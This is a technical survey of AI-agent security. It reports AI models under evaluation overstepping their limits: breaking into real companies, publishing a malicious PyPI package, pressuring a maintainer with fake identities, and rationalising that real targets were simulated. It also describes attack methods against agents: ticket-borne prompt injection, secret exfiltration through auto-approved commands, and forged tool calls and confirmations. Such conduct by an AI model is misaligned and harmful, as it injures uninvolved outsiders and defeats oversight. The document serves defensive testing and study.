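The vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer found run through one agent's own tools. The platform around an agent can add steps that aren't in the agent's list of tools, such as handing a task to a second agent or publishing the first agent's output. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers demonstrated attacks through such steps in products from ServiceNow, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Vercel. In some of these attacks, a tool ran without any model calling it.

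### How one ServiceNow agent enlists another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its AI platform, Now Assist, lets a customer deploy several agents, each with its own job and tools. In 2025, Aaron Costello, who led research at a security company, found that text in a ticket could make a harmless-looking agent pass work to more powerful ones (The Hacker News, November 2025).

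In his own account for AppOmni, the company he worked for, Costello traces the behaviour to three conditions that Now Assist met by default:

- The language model behind the agents has to support "agent discovery", which lets agents find one another. Both models that customers could choose did so.
- The agents have to belong to the same team. Now Assist puts all the agents deployed to one chat assistant on the same team, often without the customer realising it.
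- Each agent has to be "discoverable", a setting that Now Assist turns on when somebody publishes the agent.

When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for the most suitable discoverable agent on the team, and a second component passes the task to it. According to Costello, most users and even platform administrators don't know these components exist.

Unless the customer has configured them differently, the agents work with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. If an administrator asks an agent to process a ticket from a junior employee, the agent has the administrator's access while it reads what the employee wrote.

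Costello demonstrated the consequences with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, on a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads and categorises support tickets. The other can read, create and update records in a broad group of database tables. Costello created an account that could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. From that account he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions to copy in the text of a confidential ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator had the first agent process the planted ticket, the agents copied the confidential text into it. The attacker's account owned the planted ticket, so the attacker could open it and read the text.

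ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user new roles, including administrator, and to email record contents out of the system. He doesn't report how often the attacks failed, so the tests show that they were possible but not how reliably they worked. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, but the finding doesn't depend on its word alone because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

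### Why ServiceNow called the behaviour intended

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the agents were working as intended, and the company clarified its documentation. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow planned no changes to the product.

ServiceNow's position is defensible, because customers may want agents to cooperate and can change each of the settings that allow it. The administrator in the demonstration also had the right to read one ticket and edit the other. Costello himself said that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default options. He objects that customers can easily overlook those options, and that an administrator's access was used to carry out a request from somebody who didn't have that access.

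The attacks also worked only when the agents' tools could run without a person approving each action, a condition Costello doesn't list among the three defaults. In Now Assist's supervised mode, the user reviews an action before it runs, and Costello recommends this mode for any tool that changes records or sends email. A separate system setting, off by default, can override supervision for every tool of an agent that has at least one unsupervised tool. A customer with all three discovery defaults in place could therefore still stop the attack if the person reviewing the action noticed something odd about it.

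Costello's other main recommendation is to split agents into small teams, each with only the agents that one job needs. An attacker who injects an instruction can then misuse only the affected team's tools.

Whether this behaviour counts as a bug affects how it gets tested. A vendor that regards it as intended has no fix to release, so a company that retests its agents after every security update will have no update to prompt a test of it. The revised documentation makes the behaviour a declared part of the attack surface, but only for testers who read the platform's manual as well as the agents' tool lists.

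### What separate tests of each agent would find

Suppose one tester examines the categorising agent and another the record-management agent. The first tester plants an instruction in a ticket and finds that the agent has no tool for changing records. The second asks the record-management agent to copy a confidential ticket. The agent correctly complies when the tester uses an administrator's account, and the platform correctly denies access when the tester uses an ordinary one, so both agents pass.

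The failure appears only when both agents are on the same team and the person who runs the agent has more access than the person who wrote the text. A tester who plants the instruction and triggers it from the same account would also miss the failure, because the agent could reach only what the tester already could.

If Tᵢ is the set of tools on agent i's own list, the tools that an instruction planted with agent i might reach are

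Rᵢ = the union of Tⱼ over every discoverable agent j on the same team

If a team has ten agents, each with three tools that no other agent has, every agent lists three tools but could reach 30. Adding an eleventh agent with three new tools would raise the reach of the other ten to 33 without changing their lists. The formula gives an upper limit, because the Orchestrator may not choose the agent that the attacker wants and the user's permissions still apply. Still, it makes sense to test the team rather than each agent alone, and to test it again whenever an agent is added.

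### Coding agents in automated build pipelines

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that check, assemble and publish a software project. Some projects on GitHub run a coding agent in the pipeline to handle bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public project, and the pipeline may hold passwords and access tokens that allow changes to the code.

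Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in their makers' own GitHub repositories, using default or officially recommended configurations. He described the results in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) and presented them in August at Black Hat, a security conference. Novee sells automated security testing, so it gains from the publicity, but all three companies changed something in response.

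In the basic pattern, two decisions can together publish a secret, though neither is wrong by itself, as Meged points out. A stranger submits a bug report containing commands, and the agent asks to run them. The harness approves because the commands look safe, for example because they only read data. The workflow then posts the output in the public discussion, as it does by default.

This differs from a chain among the agent's own tools because the workflow does the publishing, whatever the agent was working on. A tester checking the tool list would find a command that reads a file and nothing that sends data to strangers. The record of tool calls would look equally harmless. The command is accurately labeled "read-only", but whether reading a file does damage depends on who sees the result.

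### Anthropic's three rounds of fixes

In *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Witts (2026) reports that Meged found three vulnerabilities in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Anthropic's harness ran 23 security checks on commands. In the first round, the checks treated part of a command as harmless text, but the program that received the command treated that part as the location of another program to run, so an attacker could run their own code.

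Anthropic then removed the agent's access to Bash, a command shell, but Meged got secrets out through commands that the harness still approved automatically because they only read data. After the next patch, he used public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, instead.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes the trust decision behind the last round. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages was pre-approved to fetch any page on huggingface.co, including pages an attacker could create. These requests needed no permission from the user and bypassed the setting that restricts the agent to certain tools, so even a strict list of allowed tools did not block them. The flaw affects versions from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163.

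A firewall rule that allowed Hugging Face by name would not have stopped this leak, because the traffic went to an approved site. A tester who planted a fake password and searched the public comments for it might also have missed the leak, because the information left as a pattern of requests rather than as readable text.

Meged told Help Net Security that Anthropic's patches were neither inadequate nor lazy, and that each closed the specific hole he had reported. But he also learned from each patch where the new boundary was and where to look next. He thinks paying a reward for each bug encourages a company to consider the matter closed while the underlying weakness remains. His three rounds fit that description, though a single sequence of findings can't show how many holes are left.

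### Google's list of allowed commands

In Google's case, the declaration was wrong. Its command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, let users list the commands the agent could run, but ignored the details of that list in "yolo" mode, which skips requests for approval. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, gives the example of a list that permits only echo, a command that prints text. With that list, the agent could still run any command.

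The configuration declared one harmless command, but the agent could do anything the pipeline's account could do. A tester who trusted the configuration would have written test cases only for printing text. Google's guidance recommended a strict list for workflows that read issues from strangers, so the users most likely to rely on the list were also those who most needed it to work.

The advisory also reports that when Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. A pipeline that reviews strangers' contributions might therefore load settings that a stranger had written. Witts reports that Google's attempt to keep secrets away from the agent's commands failed, because a command could still get the secrets from the program that had started it.

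Google published the advisory in April 2026 with a severity of 10.0, the maximum, and credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI applies the list in yolo mode and no longer trusts a folder in an unattended run unless the user has told it to. The change can break existing pipelines, and Google warned that some might fail without an error message. Pipelines that always download the latest version received the fix automatically, but users who had pinned an older version had to update it themselves.

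Meged considered this response better than repeated patching because Google presented it as a change to the trust model. By September, however, Google had deprecated Gemini CLI, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). It did so without fixing a separate flaw in how the program checks pinned plugins, so existing installations still have that flaw.

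### OpenAI's shared workspace

OpenAI's Codex repository had a workflow for finding duplicate issues that ran Codex twice in a shared folder, the second time with more privileges. Codex reads a project's standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. An attacker could get the first run to write instructions into that file, and the second run would load them as trusted. Testing either run alone, starting from a clean folder, would not reveal this vulnerability.

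OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs, so the second job no longer picks up what the first leaves behind. It also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026). Both accounts of OpenAI's response are press reports on Meged's research.

Witts writes that all of Meged's vulnerabilities now have patches. This is true of OpenAI's repository, but Underhill points out that other companies that copied the two-run design have to separate their own jobs. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it attacked. An attack on one of these could still fail, since the repository may hold no valuable secrets or give the agent few permissions.

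Meged advises companies to find the next stage that uses each thing the agent produces or can alter, and to ask what permissions that stage has. That stage should also check for itself whether the data is safe to use. Meged summarized the advice as "Read the defaults, not the documentation." To apply it, a tester needs the workflow files, the default settings and a list of everywhere the output goes.

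### Tool calls that no model made

Meged's attacks still needed a model to read the attacker's text and act on it. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi of the company Stealth presented CoreBreak, a group of flaws that let an attacker skip that step. The affected software treated correctly formatted data as valid without checking that a tool call had come from the model, or that a person's approval of it was genuine (The Hacker News, 2026).

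The flaws had different conditions, which matter for judging who was at risk.

| Product | What an attacker needed | What the software failed to check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore harness | A login that allowed requests to the agent | Whether a tool call in the latest message came from the model | AWS's servers have rejected such calls since 31 July 2026 |
| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK), tool confirmations | A way to alter or add events in the agent's session history | Whether an approval matched a real call that was waiting for one | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
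| Google ADK, resumable mode (off by default) | A way to submit a user message containing a tool call | Whether the user or the model had written the call | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
| Vercel's harness packages for Codex and OpenCode | Code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox, during a session with at least one tool outside it | Whether the model had requested the call | Versions 1.0.29 (Codex) and 1.0.28 (OpenCode), 10 July 2026 |

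AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) stresses that an attacker could reach only the tools the customer had connected to the harness, so a harness with no tools gave the attacker nothing to reach. AWS made the change on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything.

AWS left a similar shortcut in Strands, an open-source package for building agents. If the latest message in a conversation contains a tool call, Strands runs it without calling the model. A contributor proposed removing the shortcut, but the project closed the proposal in June 2026 without adopting it. AWS instead added a documentation page advising developers to build the message history themselves rather than accept it from callers. Applications that let callers supply the history may be vulnerable to this attack, which following the advice prevents. According to Ingber and Ivgi, AWS regards the customer as responsible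 for this part of security. As with ServiceNow, a tester has to know the platform's documentation to learn that the behaviour exists.

The first Google flaw let an attacker with access to the session history forge a person's confirmation of a sensitive tool call, which developers could require as a safeguard. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), the software didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. The entry gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It covers only the forged confirmations, so a company that searches for fixes by catalogue number could overlook the flaw in resumable mode.

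Vercel's flaws were less severe, at 6.3, because the attacker's code already had to be running inside the sandbox, perhaps as part of a malicious software package. A sandbox is supposed to contain such code, but Vercel's software accepted requests for tools outside the sandbox from any process that appeared to be an approved helper program. It judged this by a file path that other programs could imitate. The fixed versions accept a request only if it matches a short-lived, single-use permission tied to a call the model made.

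The researchers haven't published their attack code, and the official notices don't state whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes.

### Testing for a forged call

An attacker who can forge a tool call succeeds even if the model refused every harmful request in a million tests with hostile prompts, because the forged call does not come from the model. System prompts, content filters and any other safeguards that work by influencing or reading what the model writes fail for the same reason.

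The DTap benchmark, for example, tested agents in Google's ADK, but all its attacks reached them through the model. None forged a confirmation in the session history, so neither the flaw nor its repair would have changed the attack success rate.

Ordinary software testing can find such a flaw. A tester can send a harmless forged call to a test copy of the system and check that the tool doesn't run. The tester can also compare the calls that the harness carried out during a session with the calls that the model issued. Each executed call should match a separate issued call with the same tool and arguments. The record of issued calls has to come from the harness's own connection to the model, because an attacker who can edit the conversation history can add the forged call to it.

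This comparison would have no effect on the attacks that Costello and Meged demonstrated, because in those the model really did request each action.

### How little a command shell declares

Some tools make a tool list almost meaningless even when the harness enforces it correctly. One is a command shell, a program that accepts typed commands and can start any other program on the computer. If the company gives its office assistant a ninth tool, run_command, with the description "Run a command on this computer", the assistant may be able to delete files, install software or contact outside servers. Removing send_mail from the list would no longer guarantee that the assistant can't send email, because it might do so by running a command.

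The description of run_command is true, and in a sense it declares all these abilities, but a tester can't turn it into a manageable set of cases. With 100 programs installed, there are 100³, or one million, ways to run three in a row, before counting the options and files that each program accepts. The behaviours that matter are somewhere in that set, but a tester can't tell from the description which they are.

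*Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which the chip company NVIDIA published in July 2026, describes what attackers can do with such tools. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, had spent six months assessing agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the team names four failures that it typically saw in agents it could exploit:

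- Anyone on the company's network could use the agent, even when it held one person's credentials.
- The agent had tools that let it run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited the agent's outgoing network connections.
- The agent could read passwords and access tokens in plain text.

The team doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many had each failure, so the list shows which failures recurred but not how common they are. A shell's one-line description is uninformative because it omits the facts that determine how dangerous the tool is. The same command tool is far less dangerous if only its owner can use it, it runs in an isolated environment, it can't contact outside servers and there are no passwords within reach.

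A list of permitted commands offers limited protection. Developers routinely let coding agents run a project's tests or install software packages, and a second model that reviews commands will probably classify both as normal. But tests and packages can contain any code, so an attacker who can influence either one can get the agent to run a malicious program through a permitted command. NVIDIA still recommends a strict list when an agent must have a shell, combined with isolation and network limits.

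Removing the shell doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. An agent with only a tool for writing files may be able to change a settings file that another program later loads and applies. The attacker's code can then run without the agent ever running a command. OpenAI's AGENTS.md case was similar, except that a second agent loaded the file. The NVIDIA team therefore recommends that the operating system confine an agent's writing to a folder from which nothing runs.

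Blocking outgoing connections made the team's attacks slower and less reliable, because the team had to do everything through conversation with the agent. The team still got several agents to reveal passwords in the chat window, which a network rule doesn't cover, by leading them on in small steps. System prompts that forbade risky behaviour were also weak protection. The team often claimed to be debugging the agent or to be an administrator, and the agents regularly complied. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the team remote control.

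A more useful declaration for run_command would state which account the command runs under, which programs and folders that account can use, which servers it can contact and which credentials it can read. Those permissions limit what the agent can do, whatever commands the model writes. Credentials need particular care because an attacker who copies one can use it elsewhere after the agent has stopped. NVIDIA recommends keeping permanent credentials out of the agent's environment. If a task needs access to another system, the agent should get a token that covers only that task, and the company should revoke it as soon as the task ends.

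## Test environments that had internet access by mistake

The danger of a command shell depends largely on which servers it can contact, and testers can be wrong about that even in an environment built for testing. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. The test environments should have been closed to the internet but were connected to it.

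The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. The prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but it set no limits on where to look for the flag. Some of the machines Claude got into during the exercises could reach the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The models also ran without the usual misuse filters, because the tests measure what a model can do when nothing blocks it.

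In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

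In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

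The third case involved an unreleased research model. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It stopped when it worked out that the machine had no connection with the exercise.

The earliest of these runs date from April, and the first incident went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed the restrictions on a test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found the three incidents by the next. It reviewed 141,006 runs, six of which had led to a break-in. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

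### Meta, Google and the testing firm

Meta, in a much shorter statement, blames a misconfiguration by Irregular that "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet", as quoted from CNN by Willison (2026). The quoted statement doesn't include the date of the run or what Meta changed afterwards. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) adds that the model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service and that Meta was still investigating. Mann, citing unnamed sources, reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems.

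Google confirmed its case only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. During tests in May, Gemini was looking for information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it guessed a password to the real company's service. In two other cases, it searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them to get into those companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

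ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's claim that Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage. Google also said it didn't need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, who said that Google made sure the companies knew and that it worked with its partner on changes to the testing process. She doesn't specify the changes in the quoted statement.

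OpenAI had a similar case, separate from the one at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), its model had also been told it had no internet access, and it attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name.

| Developer | When the runs took place | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July, in its own review | 30 July |
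| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the model helps a malicious employee access a company's production database. The instructions gave the fictional company's name and the addresses of its machines inside the test network. Irregular normally checks that such names aren't already in use, but it missed a little-known real domain that matched this one. Several developers' models attacked that domain, so adding up the developers' figures probably counts some victims more than once.

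A shared name can't explain all the cases, though. Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and the malicious package had nothing to do with a company's name. All the cases involved an open internet connection. Irregular's post also leaves out the total number of incidents, as The Record noted in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but when The Record covered the post, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had come forward.

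### The AI Security Institute's deliberate access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

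| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

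Going by the figures, Mythos 5 seems more prone to this than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these messages. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. So 9 out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act this way without anything left behind by earlier agents.

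The prompt also didn't explain what the agents could do with the internet, although it named the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this accounts for all the behaviour, because some agents went outside the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

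AISI found the problem within about three days. On 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. But AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself that could have blocked an action as it happened.

### Reach and tendency

An agent's reach is the set of systems it can contact and act on. Its tendency is how often it acts on them without permission, given a particular task and instructions. Irregular and its customers wrongly thought that the agents could reach nothing outside the test network. AISI knew what its agents could reach, and it learned something about their tendency.

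Testers can establish reach without running a model at all, by examining the network. Tendency shows up only when an agent has a chance to misbehave, and a rare tendency may take thousands of runs to appear. If q is the chance that a run with an open connection ends in an attack on an outsider, the chance of at least one attack in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If q were exactly 1 in 10,000, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one attack, and 20,000 runs would have an 86% chance. Closing the connection reduces the chance of an attack through it to zero, whatever q is. At this scale of testing, a low tendency to attack is weak protection if nobody has checked what the model can reach.

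AISI's 10 runs in 122 (8%) and Anthropic's 6 in 141,006 (0.004%) aren't comparable rates. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it doesn't report how many had an open connection. The tasks and models also differed, so the two figures can't show whether agents misbehave more when they know they have internet access.

How a model tends to act depends on what it believes about its situation, so blame is hard to assign. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment, since Claude had been given false information. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still listed an operational failure but added two alignment problems. One is motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing it is in a simulation.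 The other is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This assessment also covers the AISI runs, and Anthropic is still investigating. The later view fits the Opus 4.7 runs better, because a false prompt can't fully excuse a model that continues after recognising that a system is real.

Anthropic has also studied what models tend to do without letting them reach any real system, by having a second language model make up the result of every tool call. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 environments in which it knew a model could cheat. In the simulations, that model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outsiders, while several publicly available Claude models behaved much less badly. Such tests can't hurt real outsiders, but a model may act differently when it knows its targets are real. Mythos 5 went ahead with its malicious package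 after deciding that its surroundings were simulated.

### Harm to outsiders and unclear scores

Unlike the agents in AgentDojo's simulation, those in Irregular's exercises attacked computers over a network. Keeping that network closed off from the internet was the main protection for people outside the exercises, who had not agreed to a test or been warned of one.

Most of the break-ins needed little skill. Agents guessed weak passwords, used credentials left in public and exploited common flaws. AISI therefore recommends ordinary security measures to potential targets. It points them to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on preparing for frontier AI's growing cyber capabilities, and encourages them to join the centre's free Early Warning service and to require Cyber Essentials, a basic security standard, throughout their supply chains. These measures make an agent less likely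 to break into other systems after it leaves a test environment, but they don't prevent it from leaving.

An undeclared internet connection also makes the test's results harder to interpret. An offline exercise is meant to measure what a model can do with the tools supplied. With internet access, the model might raise its score by downloading a better tool or looking up a technique, or lower it by spending hundreds of steps attacking the wrong company.

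Suppose a model captures the flag in 120 of 200 runs, a score of 60%. Network logs record internet use in 10 of those 200 runs, 7 of which succeeded. Without the connection, anywhere from none to all of the 10 might have succeeded, so the score would have been between 56.5% (113/200) and 61.5% (123/200). Dropping the 10 runs gives 59.5% (113/190), but this could be misleading. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model went outside the test environment because it couldn't reach its intended target, so the dropped runs may be unusually hard or broken. Evaluators need network logs to identify which runs to examine.

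An undeclared internet connection can also distort comparisons between models. Irregular usually tests a new model alongside an older one. If both have the connection and only the new one finds it, part of the difference in their scores comes from that discovery. In their accounts, neither Irregular nor Anthropic reports whether anyone recalculated a score.

### Checking the environment before and during a run

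Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block all outside connections from the test environment by default, except the one to the model. It has also asked them to verify this before every evaluation.

The simplest way to check for internet access is to run a small program on each machine that tries to contact a server the testers control, and to start the evaluation only if every attempt fails. The program has to run on the machines the agent might break into as well as the one where the agent starts, because in Anthropic's incidents the connection was on machines that Claude accessed along the way. It should also try name lookups and package downloads, which may work even when ordinary web pages don't load. Running it once with the connection deliberately open would confirm that it can detect a connection.

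This finds paths that are already open, but an agent may be able to open a new one. Anthropic therefore wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds.

Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution. If the target is offline, the agent may look for others, as happened in the exercise where the research model scanned 9,000 other targets. The prompt should forbid internet access rather than state that there is none. If the prompt states "You do not have internet access" and the connection is open, the model has a reason to treat every real website as fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the connection is open.

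Monitoring is harder in a hacking exercise because, as Irregular points out, the logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out, and most existing detectors flag them all. In a sealed environment, a monitor can check for traffic to addresses outside the test network instead of trying to recognize attacks. Any such traffic is a fault, apart from the connection to the model. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then ends the task and alerts a person.

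That rule doesn't work when a test needs the internet, and Irregular argues that some tests do because real attackers use it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks; all its other evaluations already had them. If agents need access only to download tools, testers could put copies inside the environment and keep the connection closed. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time.

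In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. The order of events in July supports a duty to disclose. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later that OpenAI's models had used the same open connection.

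## ACaM: working out an agent's capabilities from its code

A tester can find out which servers an agent's machine can contact, but also needs to know what the agent's tools might send to them. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works this out from the agent's source code, without running it. The program, developed by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and IBM, combines conventional code analysis with a language model. On agents whose capabilities were already known, it was more accurate than either method alone. It also found serious flaws in real agents, although a language model, rather than a person, checked most of those findings.

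ACaM looks for capability laundering, in which an agent has a dangerous ability that no tool's description declares. The simplest case is a weather tool that also sends out a file of passwords. Comparing one tool's description with its code, as DCIChecker does, can expose that case, but not an ability that arises only when several tools share data. ACaM therefore models all of an agent's tools together.

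### A token that reaches the wrong service

Santra and colleagues explain the method with an agent that has two tools. The get_news tool fetches headlines on a topic. It reads an access token from NEWS_API_TOKEN, an environment variable (a setting that programs on the computer can read). It stores the token in shared memory named STATE, which also holds the user's language, and sends the token to the news service to identify itself. The sync_prefs tool backs up the user's preferences by sending all of STATE to a preferences service. If the agent calls sync_prefs after get_news, it also sends the token, which the preferences service doesn't need.

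Neither tool leaks the token when tested alone, because sync_prefs has no token to send until get_news has run. A record of tool calls would show only a request for headlines followed by a call to sync_prefs, which takes no arguments.

### Components, channels and starting labels

ACaM first turns the source code into a graph of components and channels. A component is a piece of program logic, such as a tool, a helper function or the loop that runs the agent. The language model has its own node, although it has no source code to analyse. A channel is anything through which data enters or leaves a function, such as a file, a database, shared memory or a network request.

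ACaM finds tools by the markers that frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI use to register them. It finds channels by applying rules about what common library functions do. A language model reviews these rules once for each codebase and can add more. ACaM then applies the rules mechanically, so if the model adds a rule about a function that doesn't exist, the rule matches nothing in the code.

Each channel gets one of three starting labels. From least to most sensitive, they are PUBLIC, INTERNAL and SECRET.

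| Channel | Starting label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS_API_TOKEN | SECRET | The name indicates a credential |
| STATE | INTERNAL | Default for shared memory |
| Request to the news service | PUBLIC | Attackers may be able to reach network data |
| Request to the preferences service | PUBLIC | Attackers may be able to reach network data |

The language model also proposes a label for each channel, and ACaM keeps either that label or the one from the rules, whichever is more sensitive. The model can therefore raise a label that the rules set too low, but it can't lower the label the rules give a password. A credential with an uninformative name could still get too low a label if neither the rules nor the model recognised it.

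The starting labels show only where sensitive data enters. ACaM next follows the data through the code, analysing the components that write to a channel before those that read from it. Because get_news copies the token into STATE, ACaM raises the label of STATE from INTERNAL to SECRET. It then records that sync_prefs reads SECRET data that get_news wrote. ACaM tracks each entry in STATE separately, so it doesn't treat the language setting as secret just because the token is also stored there. A developer could fix the leak by having sync_prefs send only the language setting.

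This order of analysis fails if two components each read what the other writes. ACaM leaves such components out of the schedule by default. None of the agents in the study had this kind of loop, but other agents might.

### Why secret data and untrusted data need separate tracks

A single scale of labels can't track both secret data getting out (a leak) and an outsider's text getting in (an injection). Suppose a tool joins a PUBLIC headline from the internet to the access token. The combined text has to be labeled SECRET because it includes the token, but that label doesn't show that an outsider wrote the headline.

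ACaM therefore tracks data in two ways. The exfiltration track follows sensitive data towards outside services, and the injection track follows outsiders' data towards the model, the agent's memory and shared state. In the example, the exfiltration track follows the token to the preferences service. The injection track follows the headlines, which get_news returns to the model and which could include an attacker's instructions. ACaM doesn't count the user's own prompt as an injection risk, because it reaches the model in every agent and so doesn't help a tester assess a particular one.

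### Nineteen properties and their possible values

ACaM describes every component with the same 19 core properties.

| Group | Number | What the properties cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | Reading and writing secrets, files, databases and shared memory, and using cryptography |
| External reach | 4 | Sending network requests, receiving outside input, starting other programs and running generated code |
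| Propagation | 4 | Where secret data can go from the component |
| Interaction with the model | 2 | Behaviour that depends on privileges, and untrusted data that enters the agent's memory |

Three similar-looking propagation properties mark different stages of a leak. A component has produces_secret_output if it passes a secret to another component, secret_in_tool_return if it returns one to its caller, and may_leak_secret if it sends one outside.

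A fixed list can't cover every pattern, so a language model also reads the whole agent and proposes extended properties. For the two-tool agent, it proposes a "relay" property, which holds if a secret leaks through shared memory. ACaM must still work out whether the property holds before the proposal counts as a finding.

Apart from one property that holds a label, each property ends up as YES, NO or UNKNOWN. If the answer depends on another component, ACaM stores a condition in the meantime. For example, it may store

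NO ∨ COND(φ)

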